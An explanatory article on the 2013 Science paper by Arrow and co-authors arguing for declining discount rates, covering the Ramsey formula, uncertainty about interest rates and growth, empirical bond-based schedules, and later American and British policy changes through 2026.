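# Arrow and co-authors (2013) on declining discount rates for future generations

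## What discounting does and what the 2013 paper recommended

"Determining Benefits and Costs for Future Generations" is a two-page article that Kenneth Arrow of Stanford University and twelve other economists published in *Science* on 26 July 2013. It concerns the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces a future benefit or cost to compare it with one today. At the time, the United States used constant rates, which stay the same however far off the benefit or cost is. Britain and France used a declining discount rate, which applies the same rate to all benefits and costs in a given year but lower rates to later years. Arrow and his co-authors argued that the United States and other countries with constant rates should consider doing the same, mainly because nobody knows what growth and interest rates will be a century from now. They argued that this uncertainty lowers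 the right rate for distant years if periods of high or low rates tend to persist.

The choice of discount rate matters most when costs come early and benefits come late. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs money now and over the next few decades, while the benefits last for centuries. Nuclear waste disposal and long-lived infrastructure raise the same problem.

### Present value and the two reasons for discounting

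Discounting is compound interest in reverse. One of the article's thirteen authors explained it that way in a lay account, the Environmental Defense Fund's *From our economists*, shortly after the article came out. A debt of $100 at 5% interest grows to $208 in fifteen years, so $208 due in fifteen years has a present value, or worth today, of $100.

The *Science* article calculates that $1,000 due in 100 years has a present value of $18.32 at a discount rate of 4%. This is 1,000 × e^(−0.04 × 100), which assumes continuous compounding; annual compounding gives $19.80. Over longer spans, small differences in the rate have an enormous effect on present value. In the lay account, a cost of $1 million that falls 200 years from now has a present value of little more than $50 at 5% and about $1 at 7%, so a government that uses either rate will in practice ignore it.

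The article gives two reasons for discounting future money. The first, based on consumption, is that people in the future will probably be richer than people now, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The second, based on investment, is that a government can set aside less than a dollar today and have a dollar later, as long as money earns a positive return. If it can earn 4% throughout, it needs to set aside only $18.32 today to pay out $1,000 in a century, so spending $100 today on another way of securing the same $1,000 would be wasteful.

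Both lines of reasoning would lead to the same rate in a market without taxes or other distortions, but they often don't in real markets. A tax on profits, for example, means that savers keep less than their investment earns. In *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (2014), Arrow, Cropper and colleagues describe a way to correct for this. The analyst calculates how much consumption society loses when a project displaces a unit of private investment, adds that loss to the project's costs, and then discounts everything at the consumption rate. They concede that this conversion is difficult, which is an argument for using the return on capital when a project mainly displaces private investment.

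### The Ramsey formula

The consumption rate has a standard formula, which economists trace to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who died in 1930:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which future wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. Britain's schedule began from δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, which give a discount rate of 3.5%.

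η is the hardest of the three to picture. Arrow and colleagues explain it as the most a richer group should give up to provide a poorer group with one more dollar. If the richer group has twice the income of the poorer, that amount is $2 when η is 1 and $4 when η is 2. If it has ten times the income, the amounts are $10 and $100. When η is zero, a dollar counts the same whoever holds it. In long-term discounting, the richer group is usually future generations, and the poorer group is the present generation, which has to pay.

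If consumption per person grows at 1.3% a year, as in the *Science* article, then after 200 years it will be 1.013^200, or about 13, times today's level. (An earlier version of the work printed 11 times.) If η = 1, an extra dollar in 200 years is then worth 1/13 of a dollar now, between seven and eight cents. If η = 2, the growth factor is squared, and the future dollar is worth about 1/175 of a dollar now, a little over half a cent. Both results use δ = 0, which means that people two centuries from now matter as much as people today.

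Discounting money is different from discounting wellbeing. An analyst who sets δ = 0 and η = 2 discounts future dollars at 2.6% a year but does not discount future wellbeing. Happiness or suffering in 200 years counts as much as the same amount today, but a dollar then buys less happiness or prevents less suffering because people are expected to be richer. If people were going to be poorer, g would be below zero and, with δ = 0, the discount rate would be negative, so an extra dollar for them would be worth more than one today.

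A positive δ discounts wellbeing itself because it comes later. At 1.5% a year, a unit of wellbeing 200 years away counts for about a twentieth as much as one today, so the dollar that was worth 1/175 falls to roughly 1/3,500. The claim that economists "discount future generations" can refer to δ or to ηg, and the distinction matters because a critic may reject δ on moral grounds without objecting to ηg.

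### The workshop and the three publications

The article grew out of a meeting that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sponsored on 22 and 23 September 2011 at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. According to Resources for the Future's *Intergenerational Discounting Workshop*, guidelines for projects within one generation were well established, but analysts had more latitude with projects that affect later generations, and EPA wanted advice on how they should use it. Maureen Cropper of the University of Maryland moderated, and she and the twelve panelists became the article's thirteen authors. The panelists included Arrow, William Nordhaus of Yale, who built a leading model of climate and the economy, and Martin Weitzman of Harvard, who had first made the case that uncertainty should lower long-term rates.

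EPA asked the panel three sets of questions. Could the Ramsey formula be the basis for discount rates over long horizons, and if so, with what parameter values? Should the rate decline over time? And how could an agency reconcile how it discounts benefits within a generation with how it discounts benefits to later generations?

The answers first came out as a discussion paper in December 2012. The *Science* article of July 2013 condensed them for readers outside economics and moved the Ramsey formula into a note. The longer 2014 article reviewed the theory and ended by criticizing American practice more sharply, concluding that a procedure for estimating a declining rate would improve on fixed rates that officials rarely update.

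In the discussion paper *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* (2012), Arrow, Cropper and colleagues report that every panelist accepted the Ramsey formula as a useful framework. The panelists also agreed that theory gives compelling arguments for a declining rate, and that an agency must apply the same rate to all benefits that occur in the same year. They did not agree on where the values of δ and η should come from.

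Some panelists took the prescriptive view, on which the two values are ethical or political choices. Many of the thirteen agreed with Ramsey that it is indefensible to discount the wellbeing of future generations, except to allow for the chance that those generations will never exist. That puts δ at zero or close to it. The British economist Nicholas Stern had used an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year in his 2006 review of climate economics. However, the 2014 article cautions that a δ of zero rests on personal belief, not economic principles, and that society at large may not share that belief.

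Others took the descriptive view that δ and η should reproduce the interest rates people accept in markets. The leading example, Nordhaus's 2007 model, sets δ at 1.5% and η at 2, and its discount rate falls from 6.5% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2095 as growth slows. Panelists who objected pointed out that those who trade most have the most weight in financial markets, and that a person who buys a thirty-year bond is providing for their own later life, not for strangers two centuries away.

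The disagreement has large practical consequences. Resources for the Future's *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context*, a magazine summary of the workshop, identifies Stern's low discount rate as the main difference between his call for aggressive action and the US agencies' estimates of climate damage.

The evidence on η also doesn't settle much, even for those who want to infer it from public policy. The discussion paper cites two such estimates: an average of 1.6, based on British income tax schedules since the Second World War, and 0.7, based on the foreign aid that rich countries give. In the 1.3% growth case with δ = 0, an extra dollar in 200 years is worth about 1/6 of a dollar today using the aid figure and about 1/62 using the tax figure, a tenfold gap between two reasonable methods. Surveys of the public might help, but some panelists doubted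 that lay respondents could understand notions like pure time preference.

Because of these difficulties, the panel treated government bond yields as a workable second best, since anyone can observe them. Arrow and colleagues advised EPA to have its Science Advisory Board approve the criteria for choosing among models and data, but they did not propose an official schedule.

### American practice in 2013 and the 2010 vehicle rule

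The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for such analyses, issued the guidance then in force in 2003. It required agencies to work out the value of a regulation twice, at 3% and at 7%. The 3% rate stood for the consumption rate, and OMB measured it by the real return on long-term government debt. The 7% rate was the average real return on private capital before tax. Where a regulation had important effects on later generations, analysts could add a further calculation at a lower rate, provided it was above zero. (OMB moved to long-term rates that fall from 2.0% to 1.1% in 2023, according to a text on the site of the American Economic Association, and President Trump later ordered the 2003 guidance back, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports.)

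Arrow and co-authors argued that using a special low rate for climate benefits leads to contradictions, and gave a U.S. rule as an example. In April 2010 the government set new emission and fuel economy standards for cars and light trucks of model years 2012 to 2016. EPA's supporting analysis, *Final Rulemaking to Establish Light-Duty Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Emission Standards* (2010), counts both the fuel that drivers would save and the climate damage that lower emissions would avert. EPA discounted the fuel savings at 3% and at 7%. It discounted the climate benefits at 5%, 3% or 2.5%, regardless of the rate it used for everything else. The government had used these three rates to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

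For 2012 to 2050, fuel savings have a present value of $1,545.6 billion at a 3% discount rate and $672.6 billion at 7%. The central estimate of climate benefits is $176.7 billion at both rates. Climate benefits therefore equal 11% of the fuel savings at 3% and 26% at 7%, although nothing about the cars or the climate has changed.

Discounted from 2050 to 2012, a dollar of averted climate damage is worth about 33 cents at 3%, while a dollar of saved fuel is worth less than 8 cents at 7%. An agency that relied on these values would give up four dollars of fuel savings in 2050 to avert one dollar of climate damage in the same year, even though people alive then would be better off with the four dollars.

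The social cost of carbon already includes a discount rate, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide spreads over many later years. EPA wanted to use the same rate to discount from the year of emission to the present. This kept the climate figures consistent with one another but made them inconsistent with the rest. The error did not decide the outcome for this rule, whose net benefits were $785.3 billion even in the 7% column, but it could decide a closer case or a choice between a measure that saves fuel and one that cuts emissions.

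A declining schedule removes the contradiction because the rate depends only on the year. France's schedule, which the 2014 article describes, is the simplest to work through. It uses forward rates, which discount from one future year back to the year before it. The rate is 4% for each of the first thirty years and 2% for each year after that. An analyst discounts a benefit forty years away at 2% for ten years and at 4% for thirty, which gives about 25 cents on the dollar, whether the benefit is fuel or averted flooding. The $1,000 due in 100 years is worth $74 today, compared with $18.32 at a constant 4%. Projects with long lives need no special rate, since the low rates apply to the later years of every project.

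Arrow and colleagues acknowledge that an agency could fix the inconsistency equally well by applying one constant rate to all benefits and costs. The case for a declining rate therefore has to rest on uncertainty about future rates.

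## Why uncertainty makes the rate fall, and the objections in theory

The *Science* article explains the effect of uncertainty with an example. An analyst has to value $1,000 that will arrive in 100 years, and thinks the interest rate over that time is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The present value is $367.88 at 1% and 91 cents at 7%, for an average of $184.40. That is about ten times the $18.32 the analyst would get by discounting at the average rate of 4%.

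The analyst should average the present values because those are what a government compares with the cost of a project. Equal changes in the rate have very unequal effects on present value. Lowering the rate from 4% to 1% adds about $350 to the value of the $1,000, while raising it from 4% to 7% takes away only about $17. The average of the two values is therefore always higher than the value at the average rate (a case of what mathematicians call Jensen's inequality), and the ratio between them grows with time, from about 2.4 at 50 years to 10 at 100 and about 200 at 200:

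| Years from now | Value of $1,000 at 1% | At 7% | Average of the two | Value at 4% | Certainty-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990.05 | $932.39 | $961.22 | $960.79 | 3.94% |
| 10 | $904.84 | $496.59 | $700.71 | $670.32 | 3.13% |
| 50 | $606.53 | $30.20 | $318.36 | $135.34 | 1.28% |
| 100 | $367.88 | $0.91 | $184.40 | $18.32 | 1.02% |
| 200 | $135.34 | $0.00 | $67.67 | $0.34 | 1.01% |

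The certainty-equivalent rate is the single rate that gives the same present value as the average of the present values under each possible rate. The table reports it as a forward rate, which applies from one year to the next. For example, $1,000 is worth $184.40 on average if due in year 100 and $182.53 if due in year 101. The first value is 1.02% higher, so the forward rate between those years is 1.02%.

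The rate falls because the 7% case contributes less and less to the average. It makes up almost half of the average value after one year, about a third after ten years, 5% after fifty and 0.25% after a hundred. The analyst still thinks 7% is as likely as 1%, but if the rate turns out to be 7%, a distant benefit is worth almost nothing today. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2015), in *Declining discount rates and the 'Fisher Effect'*, give an economic reason. High interest rates tend to go with fast growth, which would make our descendants rich, so the main reason to invest for them now is the chance that growth and interest rates stay low.

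*Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) uses the same two rates but reports the average rate between the present and the date of the benefit. This average falls more slowly, from 3.96% for a benefit one year away to 1.69% at 100 years and 1.17% at 400.

### Why persistence matters

The analyst in this example doesn't know the rate but assumes that it will never change, and most of the result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that a coin toss sets the rate at 1% or 7% each year. Over a century the high years roughly offset the low ones, and the average rate is almost always within a percentage point of 4%. The $1,000 is then worth about $19, and the certainty-equivalent rate stays near 3.96% at every horizon. With one toss every 25 years, the $1,000 is worth about $51. A declining rate therefore requires a real chance that low rates will last for generations.

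### Uncertain growth

The same result can come from the Ramsey formula, because growth is uncertain too. If yearly growth varies at random around a known average, and one year's growth has no bearing on the next, the formula gains a third term:

discount rate = δ + ηg − 0.5η²σ²

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of yearly growth, which measures how far growth typically differs from its average. Economists call the new term precautionary because people with uncertain incomes have a reason to save more. Arrow and colleagues calculate its size from American data for 1889 to 1978, when consumption grew by an average of 1.8% a year and σ was 3.6%. With δ = 0 and η = 2, the term lowers the rate by 0.26 percentage points, from 3.6% to 3.34%. They also cite an estimate by Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang that allowing for rare economic catastrophes could lower the rate by another 1.2 to 1.6 points.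 Both deductions are the same for every year, so they lower the rate without making it decline over time.

The rate declines only if growth is persistent or its average is unknown. American consumption growth is only weakly persistent. Cropper and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.3 of one year's deviation from average growth carries over to the next. That much persistence would roughly double the precautionary term in the long run, to about half a percentage point. In another model, where the economy switches between good and bad periods, the rate falls from 4.3% to 3.4% over a century.

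Uncertainty about average growth has a larger effect. Christian Gollier of the Toulouse School of Economics, one of the thirteen authors, worked out a case in which average growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3% forever, again with δ = 0, η = 2 and σ = 3.6%. The formula gives a discount rate of about 1.7% for slow growth and 5.7% for fast growth. As in the 1%-or-7% example, but with a narrower spread, the average rate for discounting back to the present falls, from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years, much like the French schedule.

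The steeper decline thus comes more from an assumption about what nobody knows than from the historical record. Weitzman defended such assumptions by arguing that investors behave as if future growth were more uncertain than past data suggest. But the choice of assumption strongly affects the rate. Arrow and colleagues note that in one of Weitzman's versions the rate falls in a straight line and eventually becomes negative, while in Gollier's examples it stays at or above zero.

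### Estimates from two centuries of American bonds

Interest rates offer a more direct test of persistence. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, collected yields on long-term US government bonds from 1798 to 1999 and estimated the fraction of a deviation in the interest rate that remains a year later. Their estimate was 0.976, so a deviation takes almost thirty years to shrink by half. The margin of error included 1, which would make the interest rate a random walk with no normal level to return to.

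The difference between 0.976 and 1 has a large effect on discount rates in the distant future. Newell and Pizer simulated 100,000 interest-rate paths for each of two models, starting from 4%. In the random-walk model, the certainty-equivalent forward rate falls to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. In the mean-reverting model, where rates drift back toward a long-run average, it stays above 3% for 200 years and reaches 1% only after 400. The present value of $100 due in 200 years is 4 cents at a constant 4%, 10 cents in the mean-reverting model and $1.54 in the random-walk model.

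Newell and Pizer found the random walk more convincing. They argued that after thirty or forty years of unusually low rates, one should expect low rates to continue. They also checked how well each model would have predicted past rates. A mean-reverting forecast made in 1899 would have been too high, and actual rates fell below its 95% range from the late 1930s on. The statistical tests were inconclusive, and gave the random walk a probability of 59% or 26% depending on how likely one thought it was to begin with.

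Groom, Koundouri and colleagues (2004) fitted more flexible models to the same data in *Discounting the distant future*, a paper with the same main title. In their preferred model, the pull toward the average and the size of the shocks can change over time. That model's forward rate falls faster than the random walk's at first but levels off at about 2%.

Freeman and colleagues then found a serious problem with Newell and Pizer's data. The series used nominal interest rates, which include inflation, up to 1950 and real rates after that. When they tested the two parts separately, without smoothing, only the nominal rates looked like a random walk. Newell and Pizer had also smoothed the data with a three-year average, which makes any series look more persistent. Freeman and colleagues therefore modeled nominal rates and inflation jointly, and still found that the discount rate declines, to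 below 3% after 25 years and below 2% after 170. That is reassuring, although they measured inflation as a ten-year average, which is also a form of smoothing.

Each group calculated the social cost of carbon to see what these schedules mean for policy, using the same projected climate damages from a 1994 model by Nordhaus. In 2013 dollars, the cost is $10.70 at a constant 4% rate, $19.50 with Newell and Pizer's random walk, $27.00 with Groom and colleagues' schedule, and $26.10 with Freeman and colleagues' schedule.

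The *Science* article gives these figures per ton of carbon dioxide, but the longer 2014 article gives the same figures per ton of carbon. The original studies show that the 2014 article is right. Newell and Pizer report $5.74 and $10.44 per ton of carbon in 1989 dollars, and inflation accounts for the difference from the later figures. A ton of carbon produces about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so $10.70 per ton of carbon is about $2.90 per ton of carbon dioxide. In either unit, the declining schedules multiply the social cost of carbon by 1.8, 2.5 and 2.4.

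Those ratios leave out Newell and Pizer's mean-reverting model, which raises the figure by only 14%. The range is much wider in *Discounting and the social cost of carbon*, which tests six declining schedules in another climate model and finds increases from 10% to a factor of 40.

The starting rate can matter more than the decline. In Newell and Pizer's calculations, simply replacing a constant 4% with a constant 2% raises the social cost of carbon from $5.74 to $21.73, which is more than any of the three declining schedules does. Bauer and Rudebusch (2021), in *The Rising Cost of Climate Change*, find that the level around which American real interest rates settle has fallen notably since the 1990s, pulling down the whole schedule. A schedule that starts at 4% may therefore give too little weight to near years as well as distant ones. (British data have since had their own study, by Freeman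 and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*.)

### Gollier's puzzle

All of these estimates are averages of present values. In 2004 Gollier pointed out that an analyst could average future values instead and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a government can spend a dollar on a project that pays off in 100 years or invest it at the market rate. The invested dollar grows to $2.72 if the rate is 1% and to $1,097 if it is 7%. The average is about $550, so by this reasoning the project must return that much to be worth a dollar today. An analyst who averages present values would require only $5.42, which is $1,000 divided by $184.40.

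A return of $550 after 100 years corresponds to a rate of about 6.3%. This rate rises toward 7% as the horizon lengthens, because the high-rate case now dominates the average.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009), published in a journal the following year. Averaging dollars across the two cases makes sense only if a dollar is worth the same in both. The $1,097 comes in the 7% case. A century of 7% returns would make people far richer than a century of 1% returns, so an extra dollar in year 100 would help them much less.

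The correction is easiest to see when η = 1, because people in Gollier and Weitzman's model then consume the same amount today whether the rate is 1% or 7%. A dollar today is worth the same in both cases, so the simple average of present values, $184.40, is correct.

People who save as much as they want to are indifferent between a dollar today and the amount it would grow to by year 100, which is $2.72 at 1% and $1,097 at 7%. A dollar in year 100 is therefore about 400 times as valuable in the 1% case as in the 7% case. If the analyst weights the two cases accordingly, the 1% case gets a weight of 99.753% and the 7% case 0.247%. The average future value is then 0.99753 × $2.718 + 0.00247 × $1,096.6, or $5.42, the same answer as before.

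For other values of η, the value of a dollar today also differs between the cases, so $184.40 is no longer exact. When η is above 1, people consume more today if returns are high, and the low-rate case gets even more weight. Gollier and Weitzman prove that the two methods always agree once the analyst makes these adjustments, and that the resulting rate falls toward the lowest possible one. They assume that the true rate becomes known right after the decision and then lasts forever. Their proof establishes how to average, but how fast the rate should fall in practice depends on the evidence about persistence.

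### Weitzman's survey of economists

Weitzman had earlier measured uncertainty in another way. For "Gamma Discounting", published in 2001, he asked more than 2,000 economists what real discount rate they would use for projects to limit climate change. Their answers averaged 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and fitted a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail of high values. For that distribution the forward rate in year *t* has a simple formula:

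forward rate = mean / (1 + *t* × variance / mean)

With Weitzman's figures, the rate is about 1.9% after 50 years and 1.2% after 100. He rounded the results into a schedule of 4% for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300 and zero after that.

Economists can disagree about the rate for different reasons. One might answer 1% because they expect slow growth, and another because they think it wrong to discount the wellbeing of future people. Weitzman acknowledged this and thought the ethical differences were much larger. Arrow and colleagues, including Weitzman, concluded that differences in values should be treated differently from uncertainty about the economy.

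The objection seems right to me in substance, and the arithmetic supports it.

Averaging present values gives the lowest rates increasing weight as the horizon lengthens, until the most patient respondents alone effectively set the discount rate. This makes sense if their low rate might turn out to be correct, but it is hard to justify as a way to settle a moral disagreement. For that, Geoffrey Heal, another of the thirteen authors, has proposed taking the median view, as a majority vote would.

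Reading the answers as forecasts creates a different problem. Arrow and colleagues cite work by Mark Freeman and Ben Groom showing that if forecasts are unbiased and independent, an analyst should pool them, and the remaining uncertainty is the standard error of the average. With 2,000 answers and a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is about 0.07 points, and the formula above still gives a rate of 3.99% after 300 years. Economists who share textbooks and data do not make independent forecasts, so the true decline would be faster, but slower than in Weitzman's schedule. The bond estimates avoid the problem because they start from today's market rate and measure only how rates have changed over time.

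### Reversing decisions as time passes

A falling rate can also lead planners to reverse a decision merely because time has passed, which economists call time inconsistency. Newell and Pizer give an example with a rate of 5% for the first 100 years and zero after that. A planner in 2000 would give up $1 in 2150 to gain $2 in 2200, because both dates are more than a century away and there is no discounting between them. But if later planners restart the schedule each year, the 5% rate begins to apply to the years between 2150 and 2200. By about 2065, it applies to enough of those years to halve the value of the gain relative to the loss, and planners would want to cancel the trade.

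Uncertainty about growth or interest rates does not by itself make decisions inconsistent over time. If planners in the 1%-or-7% example approve a project and then learn that the rate is 7%, they may regret it, but they are responding to new information. Newell and Pizer compare this to buying insurance and never needing it. Arrow and colleagues add that in the Ramsey framework, a planner who discounts wellbeing at a constant rate δ will make consistent decisions even if the discount rate for money declines.

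The problem returns when an agency publishes a schedule and doesn't update it. An analyst in 2012 would discount from 2051 to 2050 at a low, long-term rate, but an analyst in 2050 would use a higher, short-term rate for the same year. Regular re-estimation prevents this, because the rate for 2051 then changes only when the evidence does. Arrow and colleagues warned that agencies may not re-estimate often, and noted that Britain's schedule had been in place since 2003.

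Re-estimating the schedule does not help if it declines because δ, the rate of pure time preference, itself declines. This can happen when a planner combines the views of people with different values of δ, and new data on growth and interest rates do not affect it. Planners could then stay consistent only by tying each rate to a calendar year, so that a low rate chosen for 2150 still applied when 2150 was near.

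## The case for constant or risk-adjusted rates, and what governments chose

A government can accept that uncertainty lowers discount rates for the distant future and still object to a declining schedule like Britain's. It may hold that public money should earn what private investors would have earned with it, or that the discount rate should depend on how risky a project's benefits are as well as when they come.

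### What private investment would have earned

Suppose a government takes $100 that a company would have invested at 7% and spends it on a project that earns 4%. After 30 years the company's investment would have grown to $761, while the public project yields $324, leaving people alive then $437 worse off. On this view, a low discount rate harms the generations it is meant to help, so public projects should have to earn the return on private capital.

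According to HM Treasury, Britain took this approach until 2003. Freeman and Groom trace it to the early 1970s, when the Treasury wanted to do something about nationalized industries that earned much less than private firms. The American 7% rate is based on the same reasoning.

The $437 loss assumes that the company reinvests every return for 30 years. If its owners instead spend the 7% each year and keep the capital intact, losing $100 of capital costs them $7 of consumption a year forever. At a consumption rate of 2%, that stream is worth $350 today. The analyst should then enter the project's cost as $350 and discount everything at 2%, the conversion Arrow and colleagues recommended. This multiplies the cost by 3.5, however far off the benefits are. Discounting at 7% instead of 2%, by contrast, divides the value of a benefit by about 4 after 30 years and by about 120 after 100. If the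 government funds the project with taxes that people pay out of their consumption, the project displaces no investment and its cost needs no such correction.

Much of the 7% is also a reward for bearing risk. Freeman and Groom put the safe real interest rate in Britain at about 2% and the extra return on shares at about 5%. A government that requires 7% from a flood barrier is applying the return that shareholders want for bearing the risk of stock market crashes.

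The investment-return argument is about where a schedule of discount rates should start, and it does not support a constant rate. Nobody knows what private capital will earn a century from now, and averaging over the possibilities produces a declining rate, just as it does with bond yields.

### Why risk changes the rate

The *Science* article treats future benefits as certain and lets only the interest rate vary. In practice, benefits are uncertain too, and their value depends on whether they come when people are rich or poor.

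Suppose that in 50 years people will be either no richer than today or four times as rich, with equal probability. With δ = 0 and η = 1, an extra dollar is then worth either a full dollar of today's money or 25 cents. Three projects each pay $100 on average:

| Project | Pays if people are no richer | Pays if people are four times as rich | Value today | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only in the good case | $0 | $200 | $25.00 | 2.8% |
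| Pays the same in both | $100 | $100 | $62.50 | 0.9% |
| Pays only in the bad case | $200 | $0 | $100.00 | 0% |

The last project is worth four times as much as the first, although both pay the same average amount on the same date. A project's risk premium is its discount rate minus the rate for a risk-free benefit, here about 1.9 percentage points for the first project and minus 0.9 for the last. Economists summarize a project's risk by its beta, which measures how closely its net benefits move with total consumption. A toll road has a positive beta because traffic falls in recessions. A vaccine stockpile has a negative beta if its benefits come when an epidemic has damaged the economy.

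Arrow himself made the classic case for ignoring project risk in a 1970 paper with Robert Lind. They showed that a government can spread a project's risk over so many taxpayers that each one's share is negligible. Freeman and Groom consider that result hard to support on current evidence. Spreading works for risks unrelated to the rest of the economy, such as bad rock in a tunnel, but not for the toll road, because its revenue falls when taxpayers' incomes do.

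Risk can even make the discount rate rise with the horizon instead of falling. In the earlier example, the interest rate is 1% or 7% for a century, with η = 1 and δ = 0. If a project's benefits grow in step with consumption, a benefit that starts at $1 grows to about $550 on average, like the invested dollar in Gollier's puzzle. But the value of a future dollar falls exactly as fast as the benefit grows, so the project is worth $1 today in either case. The correct rate for discounting the average benefit is therefore the rising rate from that puzzle, about 6.3% at 100 years. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate for a benefit of fixed size but raises it for one that grows with the economy.

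Adjusting for risk could raise or lower the discount rate for climate policy. If floods and heat destroy a fixed share of people's wealth, cutting emissions prevents the most damage when people are rich, and the rate should be higher. If severe warming itself makes people poor, cutting emissions helps most when they are poor, and the rate should be lower. Freeman and Groom note that climate economists have long used the second argument to justify emissions cuts.

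The practical objection is that hardly anyone knows the betas. Freeman and Groom found little good British evidence on them for public projects. Some other countries publish official betas, but departments have been slow to use them, even when doing so would give them a lower rate.

### The United States since 2023

In November 2023 OMB replaced its 2003 guidance on regulations, Circular A-4. The new version dropped the 3% and 7% rates for a declining schedule, which stayed at 2.0% for more than half a century and then fell by tenths of a point to 1.1% for the most distant effects. Because the rate never exceeded 2%, $1,000 due in 100 years was worth at least $138. Under the 2003 guidance it is worth $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%.

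OMB based the 2% on the average real yield of ten-year Treasury bonds over the previous thirty years. That period includes the very low yields after the 2008 financial crisis, and critics could reasonably object that yields had risen again by 2023. They could also object that the schedule left out the return on private capital. OMB answered this second objection with the conversion described above, telling agencies to test their results by multiplying displaced investment by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2. The lower figure is for an economy in which foreign capital replaces the displaced investment. Both figures are far below the factor of 3.5 in the example above, which used the 7% return without adjustment.

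The schedule lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order (published in the *Federal Register* on 6 February) requiring OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. In April 2025 OMB also brought back the 1992 version of Circular A-94, its guidance for federal spending programs, which sets a 7% discount rate for cost-benefit analysis of public investments.

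Circular A-94 uses much lower rates for cost-effectiveness analysis, in which an agency looks for the cheapest way to reach a goal it has already chosen. OMB (2026) set those rates in March 2026 from forecasts of real Treasury yields, at 1.1% for three-year projects and 2.0% for 20- or 30-year projects. An agency therefore values $1,000 due in 30 years at $552 when it compares two ways of heating a building, but at $131 when it decides whether the building is worth having.

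The 2.0% forecast also weakens the complaint that the 2023 schedule started too low, because the administration that withdrew the schedule expects long-term safe rates to equal the schedule's starting rate. The remaining dispute is about displaced investment and risk.

### The 2026 British review

In December 2025 the British government appointed Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review the discount rate in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects. Groom had co-written the *Science* article. The two surveyed stakeholders, consulted academic experts and delivered their findings on 30 June 2026.

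The Treasury asked whether to return to the investment-return approach. Most survey respondents preferred to keep rates based on the Ramsey formula. CETEx, a research center on the economics of climate policy, took the same position in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. Freeman and Groom agreed but used market returns as a check on the formula.

Of the 1.5% that the old British formula allowed for δ, 0.5% stood for pure time preference and 1% for catastrophic risk. The old growth figure of 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom lowered it to 1.5%, close to official forecasts and to the record of the last fifty years, and raised η (which the review writes μ) from 1 to 1.25. They also deducted half a point as a precautionary term for rare economic disasters:

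0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this up to 2% because inflation-linked government bonds were yielding slightly more than 2%.

Then they added 1%, as the old formula did, but as a risk premium for the average public project. The old 1% had covered existential risk, individual deaths and obsolescence in unspecified proportions. The premium is about 0.5% in their welfare model and 1.9% based on market returns, while survey respondents favored about 1%. Using the welfare model for the whole rate would give about 2.4%, and using market returns would give about 3.9%. The recommended 3% is a judgment between the two.

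#### How much the rate should decline

Britain's old schedule relied on models fitted to American interest rates. Freeman and Groom instead used British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that the standard growth model produces hardly any decline in the discount rate, because growth varies too little and growth in one year has too little effect on growth in later years. They got a substantial decline only by allowing for the chance that the economy settles into a lasting period of faster or slower growth. The safe forward rate then falls by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and barely changes afterward.

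This supports a weaker form of the 2013 argument, since the decline again depends more on beliefs about future growth than on the historical record. Freeman and Groom cite long periods of slow growth in the historical data and survey respondents, many of whom expect growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

However, the survey answers can support a declining rate even without uncertainty. If growth were certain to drop by half a point, the Ramsey formula with η at 1.25 would lower the rate by 0.6 points, most of the 0.75. Anyone who expects growth to slow therefore has a reason for a declining rate that does not depend on Weitzman's averaging. By the same formula, the rate would rise over time if technology were expected to speed up growth.

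#### The proposed rates

The review proposed these forward rates, which the table compares with the old schedule:

| Years from now | Old schedule | Proposed, standard projects | Proposed, social insurance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Value today of £1,000 due in 100 years | £51 | £78 | £339 |

To get the £78, an analyst discounts £1,000 at 2.25% for 25 years, 2.5% for 45 and 3% for 30: £1,000 / (1.0225^25 × 1.025^45 × 1.03^30). A constant 3% rate would give £52, so the decline in rates adds £26, or 50%.

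Social insurance projects protect society against severe downturns and provide their largest benefits during them. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness and defenses against the largest terrorist attacks as examples. Such programs deliver little in most years. Because their benefits come when people are unusually poor or in danger, the review replaces the 1% risk premium with a deduction of 0.5%.

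That change of 1.5 points matters more than the decline. It multiplies the present value of a benefit due in 100 years by more than four, and raises that of £1,000 due in 20 years from £554 to £742. Departments would therefore have a strong incentive to describe their projects as social insurance, and under the review they could use the lower rate only with the Treasury's explicit consent. The size of the deduction is a judgment too. Freeman and Groom apply the same 0.5% to every qualifying project, though a program that provides benefits only in the worst disasters would merit a larger deduction than one that provides them in ordinary recessions.

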